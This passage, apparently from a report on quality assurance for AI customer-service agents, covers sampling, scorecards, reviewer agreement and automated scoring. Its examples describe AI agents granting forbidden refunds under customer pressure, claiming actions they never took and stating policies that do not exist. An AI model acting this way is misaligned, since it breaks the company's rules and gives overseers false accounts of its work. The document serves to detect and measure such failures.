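Statisticians call this approach stratified sampling. The company divides all conversations into groups, draws a random sample from each, and can review a much larger share of some groups than of others. Two useful ways to group AI agent conversations are by type of request and by whether the agent changed customer data or moved money, which the company can look up in the system record. COPC's rule that reviewers check every type of contact each quarter is a simple version of this approach.

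In the invented example below, an AI agent has 100,000 conversations in a month and the company can review 1,000. A simple random sample would include only about 20 of the conversations in which money moved, so the company reviews 400 of the 2,000 instead.

| What the AI agent did | Conversations | Reviewed | Failures found | Conversations each review represents | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
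| Gave information only | 90,000 | 300 | 3 | 300 | 900 |
| Changed customer data | 8,000 | 300 | 6 | 26.7 | 160 |
| Moved money | 2,000 | 400 | 20 | 5 | 100 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,000 | 29 | | 1,160 |

Reviewers found failures in 29 of the 1,000 conversations they sampled. This 2.9% rate overstates the overall failure rate because conversations about money make up a much larger share of the sample than of all conversations. To correct for this, the company multiplies each group's failure rate in the sample by the total number of conversations in that group. The estimates add up to 1,160 failures, or 1.16% of all conversations.

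It is easy to leave out the weights. One contributor to the Call Centre Helper discussion reviews four successful and four unsuccessful sales calls per human agent each week, which is a sensible way to compare the two kinds of call. But if someone makes ten sales in 100 calls, each successful call in the sample represents 2.5 calls and each unsuccessful one represents 22.5. In a plain average of the eight scores, successful calls would count for half, although they make up only a tenth of the person's calls.

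Stratified sampling can greatly improve the chance of catching a rare and expensive failure. Suppose the AI agent in the example issues a forbidden refund in one of every 10,000 conversations, or ten times in the month. A simple random sample of 1,000 has about a 10% chance of including at least one of the ten. All ten are among the 2,000 conversations in which money moved. The company's stratified sample includes a fifth of those, so it has a nearly 90% chance of catching at least one for the same amount of work.

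Reviewing more of the conversations that involve money leaves fewer reviews for the rest. If the ten failures were wrong answers in conversations where the AI agent only gave information, the chance of finding any of them would fall from about 10% to 3%. The overall estimate also becomes less precise, with a margin of about 1.0 percentage point either way, compared with 0.7 for a simple random sample. Each failure found in an information-only conversation adds 300 to the estimated total, so a single reviewer mistake there would change the estimate a lot.

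The rule of three also works within a group. If reviewers find no failures in 60 conversations about refunds, the failure rate for refunds could still be about 5%, however many other conversations they have checked.

Grouping conversations by what the system record shows can put some failures in the wrong group. If an AI agent promises a refund but never issues it, the record shows no payment, so the conversation goes into the large information-only group that reviewers check least. To avoid this, a company could make a separate group for conversations that mention a refund but have no payment on record.

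### When earlier samples go out of date

A sample provides evidence about the conversations it was drawn from. Applying the result to next month's conversations means assuming that neither the AI agent nor the requests will change much.

Companies may change an AI agent often, and each change restarts the sample. If a company reviews 50 conversations every working day, it has 1,000 after four weeks, and if all are faultless, it can rule out a failure rate much above 0.3%. If somebody then edits the agent's instructions, the company has only 50 reviews of the new version after one day, and the limit rises to about 6%. With an update every week, the limit would never fall below 1.2% for any one version.

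Reviews of the old version keep some value if the edit was small, but an edit's effects are hard to predict. When T-Tech trained its AI agent to address customers' needs better, the agent also made more unsupported statements. A company with a fixed number of reviews could do more in the first days after an update and fewer later. A new refund policy or a missing help article can also make earlier results obsolete, even if nobody has changed the AI agent.

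Human staff also change as people learn, leave and join, but they rarely all change on the same day, so their past scores are a somewhat better guide to next month's performance.

Requests can change just as suddenly when someone is looking for a weakness. By Meta's account, the Instagram takeovers began some weeks after it released its support assistant. A random sample from the first weeks might have contained no takeover attempts, and the rule of three would then have given a reassuring limit that stopped applying once hackers began sharing the method. Testers have to make a request themselves to find out how an AI agent handles it before any customer has made it, as the IRS did with its invented tax questions. They can also set up dummy accounts to go beyond the general questions that the IRS callers were limited to.

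## What a scorecard measures and what it leaves out

A good sample is not enough, because reviewers mostly look for the failures on their scorecard. Companies rarely publish their scorecards, but the customer research firm SQM Group has put a complete 100-point form online.

### How the points add up

SQM Group's *Customer Service QA Evaluation Form* gives 60 points for the customer's experience. Thirty of those depend on whether the customer thinks the problem is solved. An unsolved problem still earns 20 of the 30 if the company or the customer caused it, but none if the human agent did. Another 20 depend on how satisfied the customer was with the human agent, with half marks for "somewhat satisfied", and the last 10 are for a positive experience overall.

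The other 40 points are for "call compliance". The reviewer marks 24 items yes, no or not applicable, each worth between one and three points. The label is loose, since these items include showing empathy, using the customer's name and taking clear notes. Checking that the caller may access the account and obeying the law are worth two points each, so on points alone, a human agent who failed both could still score 96.

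The form therefore treats five failures as critical errors, any of which cuts the total score to zero. They are leaving a problem unsolved through the human agent's fault, giving inaccurate information, skipping the access check, breaking the law, and charging the wrong fee, which includes waiving a fee that was due. EverBright's form has a similar rule, and it also automatically fails an agent who repeats an error from an earlier review. An AI agent could keep breaking that rule, because it may repeat a mistake until someone changes the system.

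A manager can't tell from a zero what kind of harm was done, which is one reason to keep COPC's three types of critical error separate. COPC's *What are the guidelines for QA form design and attributes* recommends using customer surveys to define harm to the customer, and asking business leaders about harm to the business and the legal department about compliance breaches. A forbidden refund could be either a business or a compliance error, because COPC's *Business Critical Error* covers unnecessary costs and its *Compliance Critical Error* covers breaches of company policy as well as law. A company therefore has to choose one type or count the refund twice.

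COPC also advises scoring every item yes, no or not applicable, and limiting each item to one subject. Graded items preserve more detail, but Call Centre Helper's *30 Tips to Improve Your Call Quality Monitoring* warns that scores from 1 to 5 can be subjective and suggests a three-point scale instead.

### Legal duties behind the compliance items

Some items are on a scorecard because a law or contract requires certain words or checks. One example is Medicare, the US public health insurance scheme for older and disabled people. The agency that runs it, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), publishes its rules for the contractors that answer calls from doctors and hospitals.

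Under their agreement with CMS, contractors must announce at the start of a call that they may monitor or record it (CMS, 2021). If the caller objects, the human agent must explain that staff cannot stop the recording and offer an address for a written inquiry.

Identity checks protect private records. CMS's *Medicare Contractor Beneficiary and Provider Communications Manual* (2005) ties its disclosure rules to the federal Privacy Act and the HIPAA Privacy Rule. Medical providers identify themselves with their Medicare, national provider and tax numbers. CMS's *Update of IOM Pub. 100-09, Chapter 6, section 30.2.11* (2015) exempts the agency's own test callers, who ask only general policy questions, from these checks.

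An older scorecard described in CMS's *Quality Call Monitoring Tool* marked privacy as pass or fail and graded customer skills and knowledge separately, so a pleasant manner could not make up for an unlawful disclosure. The target was a pass rate of at least 90%, or 93% for newer contractors. An AI agent with 100,000 conversations a month could fail the privacy item in 7,000 of them and still meet the 93% target.

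Staff may also have to read out set statements. ConnexionPoint's *Quality Assurance* page tells staff who enrol customers by phone to read every disclaimer that CMS requires. If the call drops, they must repeat all the scored items for the new recording.

A transcript shows whether someone read out a disclaimer, and an AI agent that plays fixed text should pass that check every time. Identity checks are harder to judge because the transcript may show that the customer gave a date of birth, but not whether it matched the one on file. Refund rules usually come from the company, so a reviewer who knows only the law will not know when a refund is forbidden.

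### A friendly conversation with a forbidden refund

Suppose a broadband company charges $80 to customers who leave before their contract ends. It refunds the fee only if the customer reported a fault that the company failed to fix within 30 days. A customer asks the company's AI agent for a refund and says they complained about slow speeds several times. The fault log contains no such report.

The AI agent greets the customer by name, checks their identity and confirms their email address. It apologises for the slow connection, asks when the trouble began and searches the help articles. It refunds the $80 without opening the fault log. It sums up what it has done, asks whether the problem is solved, records a clear note and thanks the customer, who leaves very satisfied.

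The table scores this conversation on the SQM form, with full marks for items that do not apply, such as the one on putting callers on hold. The AI agent loses two points because it did not try to sell anything. The last column shows the score if the agent had politely refused the refund and the customer had left dissatisfied.

| Part of the form | Available | Refund, reviewer misses the breach | Refund, reviewer spots the breach | Correct refusal |
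|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem solved, in the customer's view | 30 | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Customer satisfaction | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Positive experience | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Information sharing | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Call handling | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Service quality | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Security | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Selling and fees | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| **Total without the critical-error rule** | 100 | 98 | 96 | 58 |
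| **Total with the critical-error rule** | 100 | 98 | 0 | 58 |

Without the critical-error rule, an AI agent that gives away $80 loses two points, the same as one that doesn't try to sell anything. That assumes the reviewer counts the mistake once, as the IRS does. A harsher reviewer could also mark the agent down for accuracy, correct answers, adherence to guidelines and choice of solution. The score would then be 88, which SQM calls "average".

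With the rule, the score falls to zero, but only if the reviewer spots the breach. Nothing in the transcript looks wrong, because the customer gave a plausible reason and the AI agent accepted it. The reviewer would have to know the 30-day rule and either check the fault log or notice that the AI agent didn't check it.

The correct refusal scores 58, or "needs improvement", because so many points depend on the customer's mood. Call Centre Helper describes a contact centre with excellent quality scores and very unhappy customers. The low satisfaction ratings went to staff who phoned people to say their mortgage applications had failed.

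If reviewers spot a share q of forbidden refunds, the conversations containing those refunds score 98 × (1 − q) on average under the critical-error rule. That is lower than 58 only when q is above about 41%. If reviewers catch fewer, a company that uses the scores to compare two versions of its AI agent could choose the one that grants forbidden refunds. Reporting customer satisfaction separately from the quality score would remove most of this problem.

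### Which AI failures the form would catch

The next table compares the SQM form with the ways AI agents fail. It assumes that the reviewer has only the transcript.

| Failure | On the form? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks for proof of identity | Asked about | The missing question is visible in the transcript |
| Fails to hand over to a person, or does so needlessly | Asked about | An item covers transfer and escalation guidelines |
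| States a policy that does not exist | Asked about, but not answerable from the conversation | The reviewer has to look up the real policy |
| Grants a forbidden refund | Asked about, but not answerable from the conversation | The reviewer needs the refund rules and the customer's records |
| Accepts identity details that do not match | Asked about, but not answerable from the conversation | Only the system record shows the result of the check |
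| Reveals another customer's private data | Asked about, but not answerable from the conversation | The reviewer has to know whose data it is and who may hear it |
| Claims an action that never happened | Not asked about | No item compares the AI agent's claims with its actions |
| Gives in to pressure | Not asked about | The customer's satisfaction may even raise the score |
| Mishears an amount | Not asked about | No item compares the transcript with the recording |
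| Gives many customers the same wrong answer after an update | Not asked about | The form covers one conversation at a time |

Some of these judgements depend on how broadly a reviewer reads an item. An item such as "accurate information" could cover a false claim that a refund has gone through, but the reviewer would need the payment record to tell that the claim was false.

Reviewers of human agents often have more than a transcript. The IRS records the agent's screen as well as the sound, and CMS's contractors do the same for at least 30% of incoming calls. An AI agent that works through tool calls may have no screen to record, and the closest equivalent is its system record.

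*Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging* (Laskar, Fu and TN, 2026) tested automated scoring for both human and AI agents. For human agents' calls, the scoring models answered yes-or-no questions from the transcript. When scoring AI agents, the models also received the instructions, company policies and a log of tool calls.

### Items that an AI agent almost always passes

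A scorecard item on greeting customers helps separate good human agents from poor ones if some of them forget to do it, especially if those who forget are careless in other ways too. An AI agent instructed to greet customers will probably do so nearly every time, whether or not the rest of the conversation goes well.

Information theory provides a way to measure how much less a reviewer learns. If the share of conversations that pass an item is p, the average information in each mark is

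−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

A pass/fail item provides one bit of information per conversation when a pass and a fail are equally likely, and none when the outcome is certain. An item that human agents pass 80% of the time provides 0.72 bits. If an AI agent passes it 99% of the time, it provides 0.08 bits, about a ninth as much. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues avoided such a lopsided mix by balancing the yes and no answers when they tested automated scoring, but a company that scores its own AI agent cannot choose how often the agent fails.

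Easy items also keep the total score high when an agent has serious problems. Suppose an AI agent always earns 60 points for manners and routine steps, and the other 40 depend on correct answers and actions. If it gets 5% of those answers and actions wrong, it averages 98, and if its error rate rises to 25%, it still averages 90, which is "good" on SQM's scale. In simulated support tasks by Laskar and colleagues, GPT-5.4 averaged 4.23 out of 5 for communication but passed only 45% of conversations overall.

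Some easy items are still worth keeping. The law may require a disclosure even if the AI agent reads it reliably, and a pass rate that drops from 99.9% to 95% after an update is a clear warning. Software can easily check fixed wording, which leaves reviewers more time for questions whose answers are less predictable.

### Rewriting the scorecard for AI agents

A company doesn't have to keep using a scorecard it wrote for people. COPC's standard already applies its three types of critical error to both human and digital service. *RevealCX*, COPC's assessment of a QA product, also lists a requirement to measure the quality of decisions made by digital systems that deal with customers. Practice was behind the standard in late 2021, when only 34% of organisations in COPC's survey had QA for both self-service technology and channels staffed by people.

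Laskar and colleagues published a scorecard for an LLM judge in their October 2026 study of AI agents that carry out support tasks. The judge receives the AI agent's instructions (including company policy), the criteria for success, the list of tools, and the full conversation with tool calls. Separate software also checks whether the AI agent called every required tool, whether it recovered from any attempt to use an unavailable one, and whether the conversation ended.

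| Item | Possible scores | Needed for a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Task completion | Success, partial, failure, appropriate transfer, or appropriately out of scope | Success, appropriate transfer, or appropriately out of scope |
| Following the required steps | 1–5 | At least 4 |
| Correct use of tools | 1–5 | No minimum |
| Refusing forbidden requests, protecting data and checking identity | 1–5 | At least 4 |
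| Communication | 1–5 | No minimum |
| Efficiency | 1–5 | No minimum |
| Claiming an action without a successful tool call | Yes or no | No |
| Software checks | Pass or fail | Pass |

The broadband refund should fail under these rules. The AI agent skipped a required step and granted a forbidden request, so it would score badly on two items that each need at least 4. Its friendly manner would not help, because communication does not affect whether the conversation passes. The judge would not need to open the fault log, since the list of tool calls would show a refund with no fault check before it.

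Most of these items are broad, but other researchers have written more specific questions. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test for AI agents that speak with customers, includes a check for misstated policies. The same check covers irreversible actions, such as cancellations and refunds, that the agent takes without a clear request from the customer or without first disclosing a fee or condition as policy requires. Under its instructions, the judge must not invent disclosure duties that the policy does not contain.

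*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) includes a rubric for whether an AI agent gives in to customer pressure. The judge first decides whether the agent broke policy, then whether it did so to give the customer what they had pushed for. A refund to the wrong booking does not count if nobody asked for it. Knowing the cause helps with repair, because an agent that gives in to persuasion needs a different fix from one that mixes up bookings.

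The scorecard that Laskar and colleagues published would need some changes before a company used it to assess conversations with live customers. An AI agent scores 5 on the item covering forbidden requests, data protection and identity checks whenever a conversation tests none of them. If a tenth of conversations test at least one, and the agent averages 2 on those, its average for the item across all conversations will be 4.7. A company should therefore report this score only for conversations where the item applied.

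Handovers need a stricter check as well. Under the published rules, an AI agent without a transfer tool can say it is connecting the customer to a person without triggering the item on false claims. That may be reasonable in a simulation, where there is often nobody to transfer to. But a real customer could be left waiting, so the scorecard should include whether a person received the call.

The judge is also told not to mark down an AI agent's steps or tool use over facts the agent couldn't see. This makes comparisons between models fair, but a customer misled by an outdated help article still needs the error corrected. The task completion score does depend on the outcome. Recording the cause of an error alongside that score, as COPC recommends for human agents, would show whether to fix the article, the instructions or a tool.

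Good items for live conversations are harder to write than those for planned tests. *Testing the Testers* (2025), a study of tools for testing AI voice systems, uses a yes-or-no item for whether a conversation reached the expected outcome, which the tester had set out as a list of statements. For the broadband customer, the list could include "no refund". Nobody writes such a list before a real customer calls, so the reviewer has to work out the right outcome from the policy and the customer's records. If the policy only allows refunds "in exceptional circumstances", two careful reviewers may disagree.

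A rewritten scorecard also covers only the failures someone has thought of. An open-ended question about anything else that seemed wrong can reveal new ones, and the company can then add items for them.

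## Whether human reviewers agree with one another

Studies of people scoring calls have found high agreement on some items and little more than chance agreement on others. Even with a good scorecard, reviewers have to use their own judgment when a policy is vague, such as one that allows refunds "in exceptional circumstances". Contact centres try to keep these judgments consistent through calibration sessions.

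### A calibration session, step by step

Suppose a broadband company refunds its $80 exit fee only if it failed to fix a reported fault within 30 days. A customer reports a fault on 1 March. An engineer closes the case on 28 March, but the fault comes back two days later, and a second engineer fixes it on 2 April. The company's AI agent refunds the fee.

The quality manager picks this conversation and a few others for the next session. *Call Calibration*, US government guidance from 2012, recommends sending out five or six recordings in advance and allowing at least an hour for discussion. An undated article on CustomerThink recommends at least ten calls to measure how consistent reviewers are. Random selection works poorly with so few calls. If 3% of calls contain a serious error, there is a 74% chance that ten random calls contain none, in which case the session will not show whether reviewers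 would recognise one.

Each reviewer then scores the conversations alone. Some centres score them as a group instead. Tom Vander Well, an executive at the c wenger group, considers this probably the least effective method because the loudest people dictate the result (quoted in Call Centre Helper's *How to Calibrate Quality Scores*).

At the session, a facilitator asks everyone to explain their marks. One reviewer passed the refund because the line did not work properly until day 32. Another failed it, counting the later fault as a new case because an engineer had closed the original one on day 27.

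When reviewers disagree, someone with authority has to decide between them. Vander Well says that without such a person, calibration becomes "an ongoing debate with no resolution". Here the manager rules that a fault that returns within a week is the same fault, so the AI agent was right to refund the fee. The facilitator adds the general rule to the scoring guide so that reviewers can apply it to later calls.

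*Call Calibration* suggests that reviewers on a new team should aim for total scores within five points, or 10%, of each other and narrow the gap over time. Reviewers can meet that target and still disagree about something serious. On the SQM form without its critical-error rule, two reviewers who disagreed about whether a refund was forbidden could give total scores only two points apart.

Reviewers may also give the leader's preferred answer in the session and return to their own standards afterwards. Call Centre Helper therefore recommends comparing their everyday work once each has scored at least 50 calls. For every item, the centre works out how often each reviewer gives credit and looks for anyone who differs from the team by more than ten percentage points. Fifty calls are barely enough for this, because if reviewers normally give credit on 80% of calls, the margin of error is about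 11 points. A reviewer could exceed the ten-point limit by chance or because of an unusual batch of calls.

### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of consistency is percent agreement, the share of conversations on which two reviewers give the same verdict. It is misleading when failures are rare. Suppose two reviewers check the same 1,000 calls and each flags 30 for a serious error, but only 10 calls are flagged by both. Their percent agreement is 96%, even though they agree on only 10 of the 50 calls that at least one of them flagged.

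| | Second reviewer flags | Second reviewer passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer flags | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| First reviewer passes | 20 | 950 | 970 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

Suppose two reviewers check the same 1,000 calls and each flags 30, but only 10 of the calls are flagged by both. They agree on those 10 and on the 950 that both passed, which is 96% of the calls. But two people who each flagged 30 calls at random would agree on about 94%, because nearly all the calls would pass both times.

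Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement that chance alone would produce, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

The chance that both reviewers flag a call at random is 0.03 × 0.03, and the chance that both pass it is 0.97 × 0.97. These add up to p_e = 0.9418, so

κ = (0.96 − 0.9418) / (1 − 0.9418) ≈ 0.31.

The reviewers therefore achieved a little under a third of the possible improvement over chance. If each had flagged half of the calls, the same 96% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.92.

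Researchers often call kappa values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", though these labels are conventions. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) gives 0.60 as one common minimum for strong agreement and notes that many texts argue for 0.80. For graded items, *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) uses a weighted kappa that squares the gap between two scores, so a disagreement between 1 and 5 counts sixteen times as much as one between 1 and 2.

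Kappa can fall to zero even when reviewers hardly ever disagree. In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026), two groups of people rated the quality of medical conversations. On one score, 97.05% of their ratings were identical, but kappa was −0.01. Nearly every conversation got full marks, so the ratings provide almost no evidence of whether the raters could recognise a bad one.

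Some researchers prefer Gwet's AC1 for such lopsided data, as in *LUNAR* (2026), a test of personalised language models. When two reviewers each flag a share p of calls, AC1 estimates chance agreement as 2p(1 − p). In the example above, this is 5.8%, which raises the score from 0.31 to 0.96. A supplier could truthfully report either number. An auditor learns more from the raw counts, which show that at least one reviewer flagged 50 calls and that both flagged only 10 of them.

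### What studies of call scoring have found

The most direct evidence comes from *Summarizing Behaviour* (Danieli, Balamurali and colleagues, 2016), in which eight working QA supervisors from one of Europe's largest call centre companies scored recorded calls. Three scored 288 French calls to the Paris public transport authority, and five scored 300 Italian calls to a computer help desk. They had the audio and the transcript, and marked each item pass, fail or not applicable. The table shows Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two reviewers. The Italian figures come from the second of two batches, which the researchers ran under stricter conditions.

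| Item | French calls | Italian calls |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the opening procedure | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| Follows the closing script | 0.54 | 0.94 |
| Is polite and proactive | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Gives reasons for any wait | 0.90 | 0.07 |
| Gives clear and complete information | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Answers objections reassuringly | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Is able to listen | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Listens actively and asks relevant questions | 0.08 | 0.12 |
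| Uses positive words | −0.13 | 0.15 |

Even the high agreement figures are weak evidence that supervisors can recognise failures. By majority vote, no Italian call failed the closing script or politeness items, and only three French calls failed the item about waits. On those items, the supervisors were mostly agreeing about whether the item applied. Danieli and colleagues also noticed that supervisors could agree that a call was bad but fail it on different items. A company that uses item scores to decide what to repair could therefore repair the wrong thing.

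The stricter conditions helped only a little. Average kappa across all twelve Italian items rose from 0.28 in the first batch to 0.32 in the second. Agreement on the opening procedure and the closing script improved, but agreement on the ability to listen fell from 0.50 to 0.08.

Medical telephone lines are another test, because their staff also follow set questions and decide what a caller needs. Graversen, Pedersen and colleagues, in *Quality of out-of-hours telephone triage by general practitioners and nurses* (2019), recruited 24 Danish doctors with experience of such calls. The doctors took a two-day course, scored practice calls, discussed their ratings as a group and received individual feedback. They also had a manual that described each rating for each item. Three doctors then independently scored each of 24 calls.

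On average, reviewers gave an item the same rating 40% of the time. When the researchers reduced the ratings to "poor" or "sufficient", agreement rose to 75%, partly because people agree by chance more often when they have fewer options. Two items reached 94% agreement on this simpler scale. Kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was 0.68 for whether the call handler asked to speak to the patient, but −0.03 for whether the handler made sure the advice was understandable and feasible, because almost every call passed the second item.

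The doctors agreed much more with their own earlier scores than with one another's. Each rescored one call after about six weeks, and Graversen and colleagues compared the two sets of scores using the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when repeated scores match perfectly. It ranged from 0.77 to 0.86 for the four overall ratings, compared with 0.30 to 0.40 between different doctors. Danieli and colleagues found similar consistency when two of their annotators rescored 60 calls. The correlation was 0.93 for calls first scored up to about 40 days earlier and 0.80 for calls first scored 41 to 90 days earlier.

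This pattern suggests that the doctors disagreed because they had different standards, not because they were careless. Calibration sessions should in principle align their standards, but two days of training did not. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), experts scored conversations for skill in conflict resolution and project management, and still reached only moderate agreement (kappas of 0.45 to 0.64) after several rounds of calibration. None of these studies measured the same reviewers before and after calibration, so it is unclear how much calibration helped.

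There is less evidence on how well people agree when they score AI agents. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026), three trained annotators scored 242 conversations with AI voice agents about retail and telecoms problems, and a fourth, senior annotator settled large disagreements. The annotators' average scores were close on whether the agent got key details right but far apart on whether it achieved the customer's goal despite mishearing something. Similar averages can hide disagreement about individual conversations, because an annotator's harsh scores on some may cancel out lenient scores on others, and the study does not report agreement at that level.

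### Factual items and items about manner

Reviewers usually agree more about facts than about manner. In *Metacognitive Therapy Self-Help for Anxiety-Depression*, a trial of telephone support for heart patients with anxiety or depression, two raters judged how well staff delivered specific parts of the treatment. Their kappas ranged from 0.74 to 1.00, with 24 to 29 calls per item. The Danish doctors gave identical ratings 46% of the time on medical items and 32% on communication items.

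Judgements of empathy are not always unreliable, though. *Codebook for rating clinical communication skills based on the Calgary-Cambridge Guide* gave raters detailed written instructions for scoring 83 medical consultations. The intraclass correlation between raters was 0.59 for expressing concern and willingness to help, but only 0.29 for keeping the interview to time, which sounds more objective.

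Counting can be just as difficult. Singh and colleagues asked their annotators how many turns an AI agent needed to recover from a speech recognition error. For one set of telecoms conversations, the three averages were 1.3, 4.9 and 2.0. Reviewers who disagree about when a recovery starts and ends will get different totals from the same transcript.

The wording of an item therefore matters as well as its subject. Danieli and colleagues blamed some of the low agreement on items that combined several questions. A human agent can listen well but ask irrelevant questions, and if one mark covers both, each supervisor has to decide which matters more. Reviewers should agree more on "Did the AI agent check the fault log before issuing the refund?" than on "Did the AI agent handle the refund properly?", provided they can see the log of tool calls.

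### How many reviewers and calls a stable score needs

A company that wants a reliable verdict on a single conversation may need several reviewers. *Am I getting an accurate picture*, a study of doctors handing over patients by telephone in remote areas, separated the variation in checklist scores into three parts. Real differences between calls accounted for 40%, and differences in how strict or lenient assessors were overall accounted for 22%. The other 37% arose because they ranked the calls differently.

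More assessors reduce the last two parts but not the first. If V_call, V_assessor and V_mix are the three amounts of variation, and k different assessors score each call, the reliability of their average is

V_call / [V_call + (V_assessor + V_mix) / k].

In the study, differences between calls accounted for a variance of 0.159 in checklist scores, differences in assessors' strictness for 0.088, and everything else for 0.146. The reliability of these scores is therefore 0.40 with one assessor and 0.73 with four, and it would take six to pass 0.80. Overall impressions were less reliable, at 0.28 with one assessor. If the same assessor scores every call, strictness affects all the calls equally and doesn't affect their ranking, so the reliability of one assessor's checklist scores rises to 0.52.

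Averages over many calls can be stable with fewer reviewers. In *Quality of clinical aspects of call handling*, Derkx, Rethans and colleagues (2008) had trained callers phone 17 Dutch out-of-hours centres with invented medical problems. They presented each of seven cases three times to every centre, and two medical students marked every call against a yes-or-no list of required questions and advice. The researchers had calculated from a first batch that 21 calls per centre would rank the centres with a reliability of 0.9.

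That is encouraging for a company that wants to compare two versions of an AI agent, especially if it can test both on the same cases. But 21 calls are far too few to find rare failures, and reviewing more calls will not correct the error if every reviewer applies a standard wrongly.

### When reviewers agree and are wrong

Percent agreement between two people becomes accuracy if one of them is treated as correct, as *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments* (2026) points out. A company can therefore report that its reviewers are 95% accurate when they have only matched a manager's scores 95% of the time.

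CustomerThink recommends using a manager's score as the standard because reviewers who agree with one another may still be scoring calls badly. This helps if the manager knows the policy better than the reviewers do. Otherwise, the reviewers pick up the manager's mistakes. Vander Well warns that the reviewer who differs from the team is sometimes the most accurate.

The Dutch test calls show how a whole team could make the same mistake. In two of the cases, a parent rang about a five-year-old who had vomited. The cases differed only in that one child had hit his head a few hours earlier, which the caller mentioned only if asked about head injuries. Doctors had agreed beforehand that the injured child should be seen that evening and the other could stay at home. Call handlers gave the right advice in 96% of calls about the uninjured child and 2% of those about the injured one.

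If nobody asked about a head injury, reviewers could not learn of it from the recording. Those who judged only whether the advice fitted what the caller said could all agree that it was correct. They would also credit call handlers in the other case, where the advice was right but often by luck. A checklist of required questions can expose the problem in both. Across all seven cases, call handlers asked on average only 21% of the required questions.

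A scorecard can also consistently measure the wrong thing. The RICE scale, published in 2007, rates how well staff on out-of-hours medical lines communicate. *Under-triage in telephone consultation is related to non-normative symptom description* applied it to 31 calls to a Danish medical line about patients whose problems staff may have treated as less urgent than they were. Twenty-one of the calls still scored as acceptable. Three, which scored 77%, 75% and 95%, were about a 75-year-old woman with abdominal pain who turned out to be having a heart attack.

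A company needs evidence from outside the session to find out whether reviewers are correct. An AI agent's system record can show whether a refund went through, and test conversations with planned faults have known answers. The person who wrote a policy rule can explain what it was meant to say. *Am I getting an accurate picture* could not check medical handovers in a similar way, because patients' records were spread across many providers and difficult to trace.

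### Using calibration for AI agents

A calibration session can reveal that a policy is unclear before an AI agent applies it thousands of times. In the broadband example, reviewers disagreed because the 30-day rule did not cover a fault that came back. The AI agent had the same incomplete rule. It happened to apply the reading that the manager later approved, but it might apply the other one if a customer words the request differently. The new sentence in the scoring guide therefore also has to go into the AI agent's instructions, or reviewers will mark the agent against a rule it never received.

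Sessions can also produce reference labels, the verdicts that a company treats as correct when it tests other reviewers or an LLM judge. These labels need to be much more accurate than one person's opinion. Suppose 30 of 1,000 conversations contain a serious error, and a reviewer finds 20 of them and wrongly flags 10 other conversations. If the company tested a perfect judge against that reviewer's labels, the judge would appear to miss 10 errors and raise 10 false alarms.

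Using several reviewers can improve the labels if their mistakes are independent. When three people are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right 97.2% of the time. Calibration makes this less effective, because people who have learned the same misreading will make the same mistake and outvote anyone who reads the policy correctly. A company should therefore keep the scores from before the calibration discussion, which show how much reviewers disagreed, and use the final ruling as the label. Conversations that reviewers still disagree about after the ruling are poor test cases until someone clarifies the policy.

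Agreement also depends on training. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 online workers assessed 900 replies from AI assistants. Agreement between each worker and the average of the others was only 0.32 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. The researchers often sided with an LLM judge over the workers, and suspected that the workers lacked knowledge or time.

Calibration cannot find failures in conversations that were not chosen for a session, and it cannot supply missing evidence. If reviewers cannot see the payment record, discussing whether a refund went through will only make them more confident in the same guess. A ruling also does not correct the AI agent's earlier conversations.

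Careful scoring is also slow. The Danish doctors spent 20 to 30 minutes on each call, and the annotators in the study by Singh and colleagues spent roughly 24 to 36 minutes on each conversation. At half an hour per conversation, three reviewers who each label the same 500 conversations would need 750 hours in total, plus time to discuss their differences.

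## Scoring every call by software, from speech analytics to language models

Reviewers who spend half an hour on each conversation would need 50,000 hours to score the 100,000 conversations that a busy AI agent might handle in a month, so a company that wants every conversation scored has to use software. Contact centres were scoring calls with software long before language models could do it. The older method, speech analytics, transcribes calls and searches them for words, phrases and silences.

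### From recording to score

If the telephone system records the caller and the human agent on separate channels, the channel identifies the speaker. If both voices share one channel, a program has to cut the recording into stretches of speech and group the ones that seem to come from the same person. Mistakes matter because the same word can mean different things depending on who says it. Park (2008), in *Your Call May Be Recorded for Automatic Quality-Control*, gives the example of "appreciate" near the end of a call. From the caller it may mean that the problem is solved, but from the human agent it is probably just good manners.

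Speech recognition software then transcribes the words and records when each one starts and how long it lasts. The usual measure of its mistakes is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number spoken. Park's system, which IBM built for calls to an automotive company, had a word error rate of 26.4%, even though IBM had trained it on about 340 hours of that company's calls. Speech recognition has improved greatly since then.

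Analysts write phrase rules to search the text. A rule for a recording notice might check whether the human agent says "recording this call" in the first 30 seconds. The word timings also show silences. Park counted any silence of more than five seconds as long, and used the number of filler words such as "umm" as a sign that the human agent was struggling. The text doesn't capture tone, so some programs measure pitch, loudness and speaking speed in the audio as rough signs of anger or stress.

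The simplest way to turn all this into a score is to give points for each rule the call satisfies. Park's system was instead trained on calls that people had already scored. It had a separate statistical model for each question on the company's form. The models used 20 features of the call, including phrases, silences and whether certain stages occurred, such as arranging a follow-up, which suggests that the problem was not solved.

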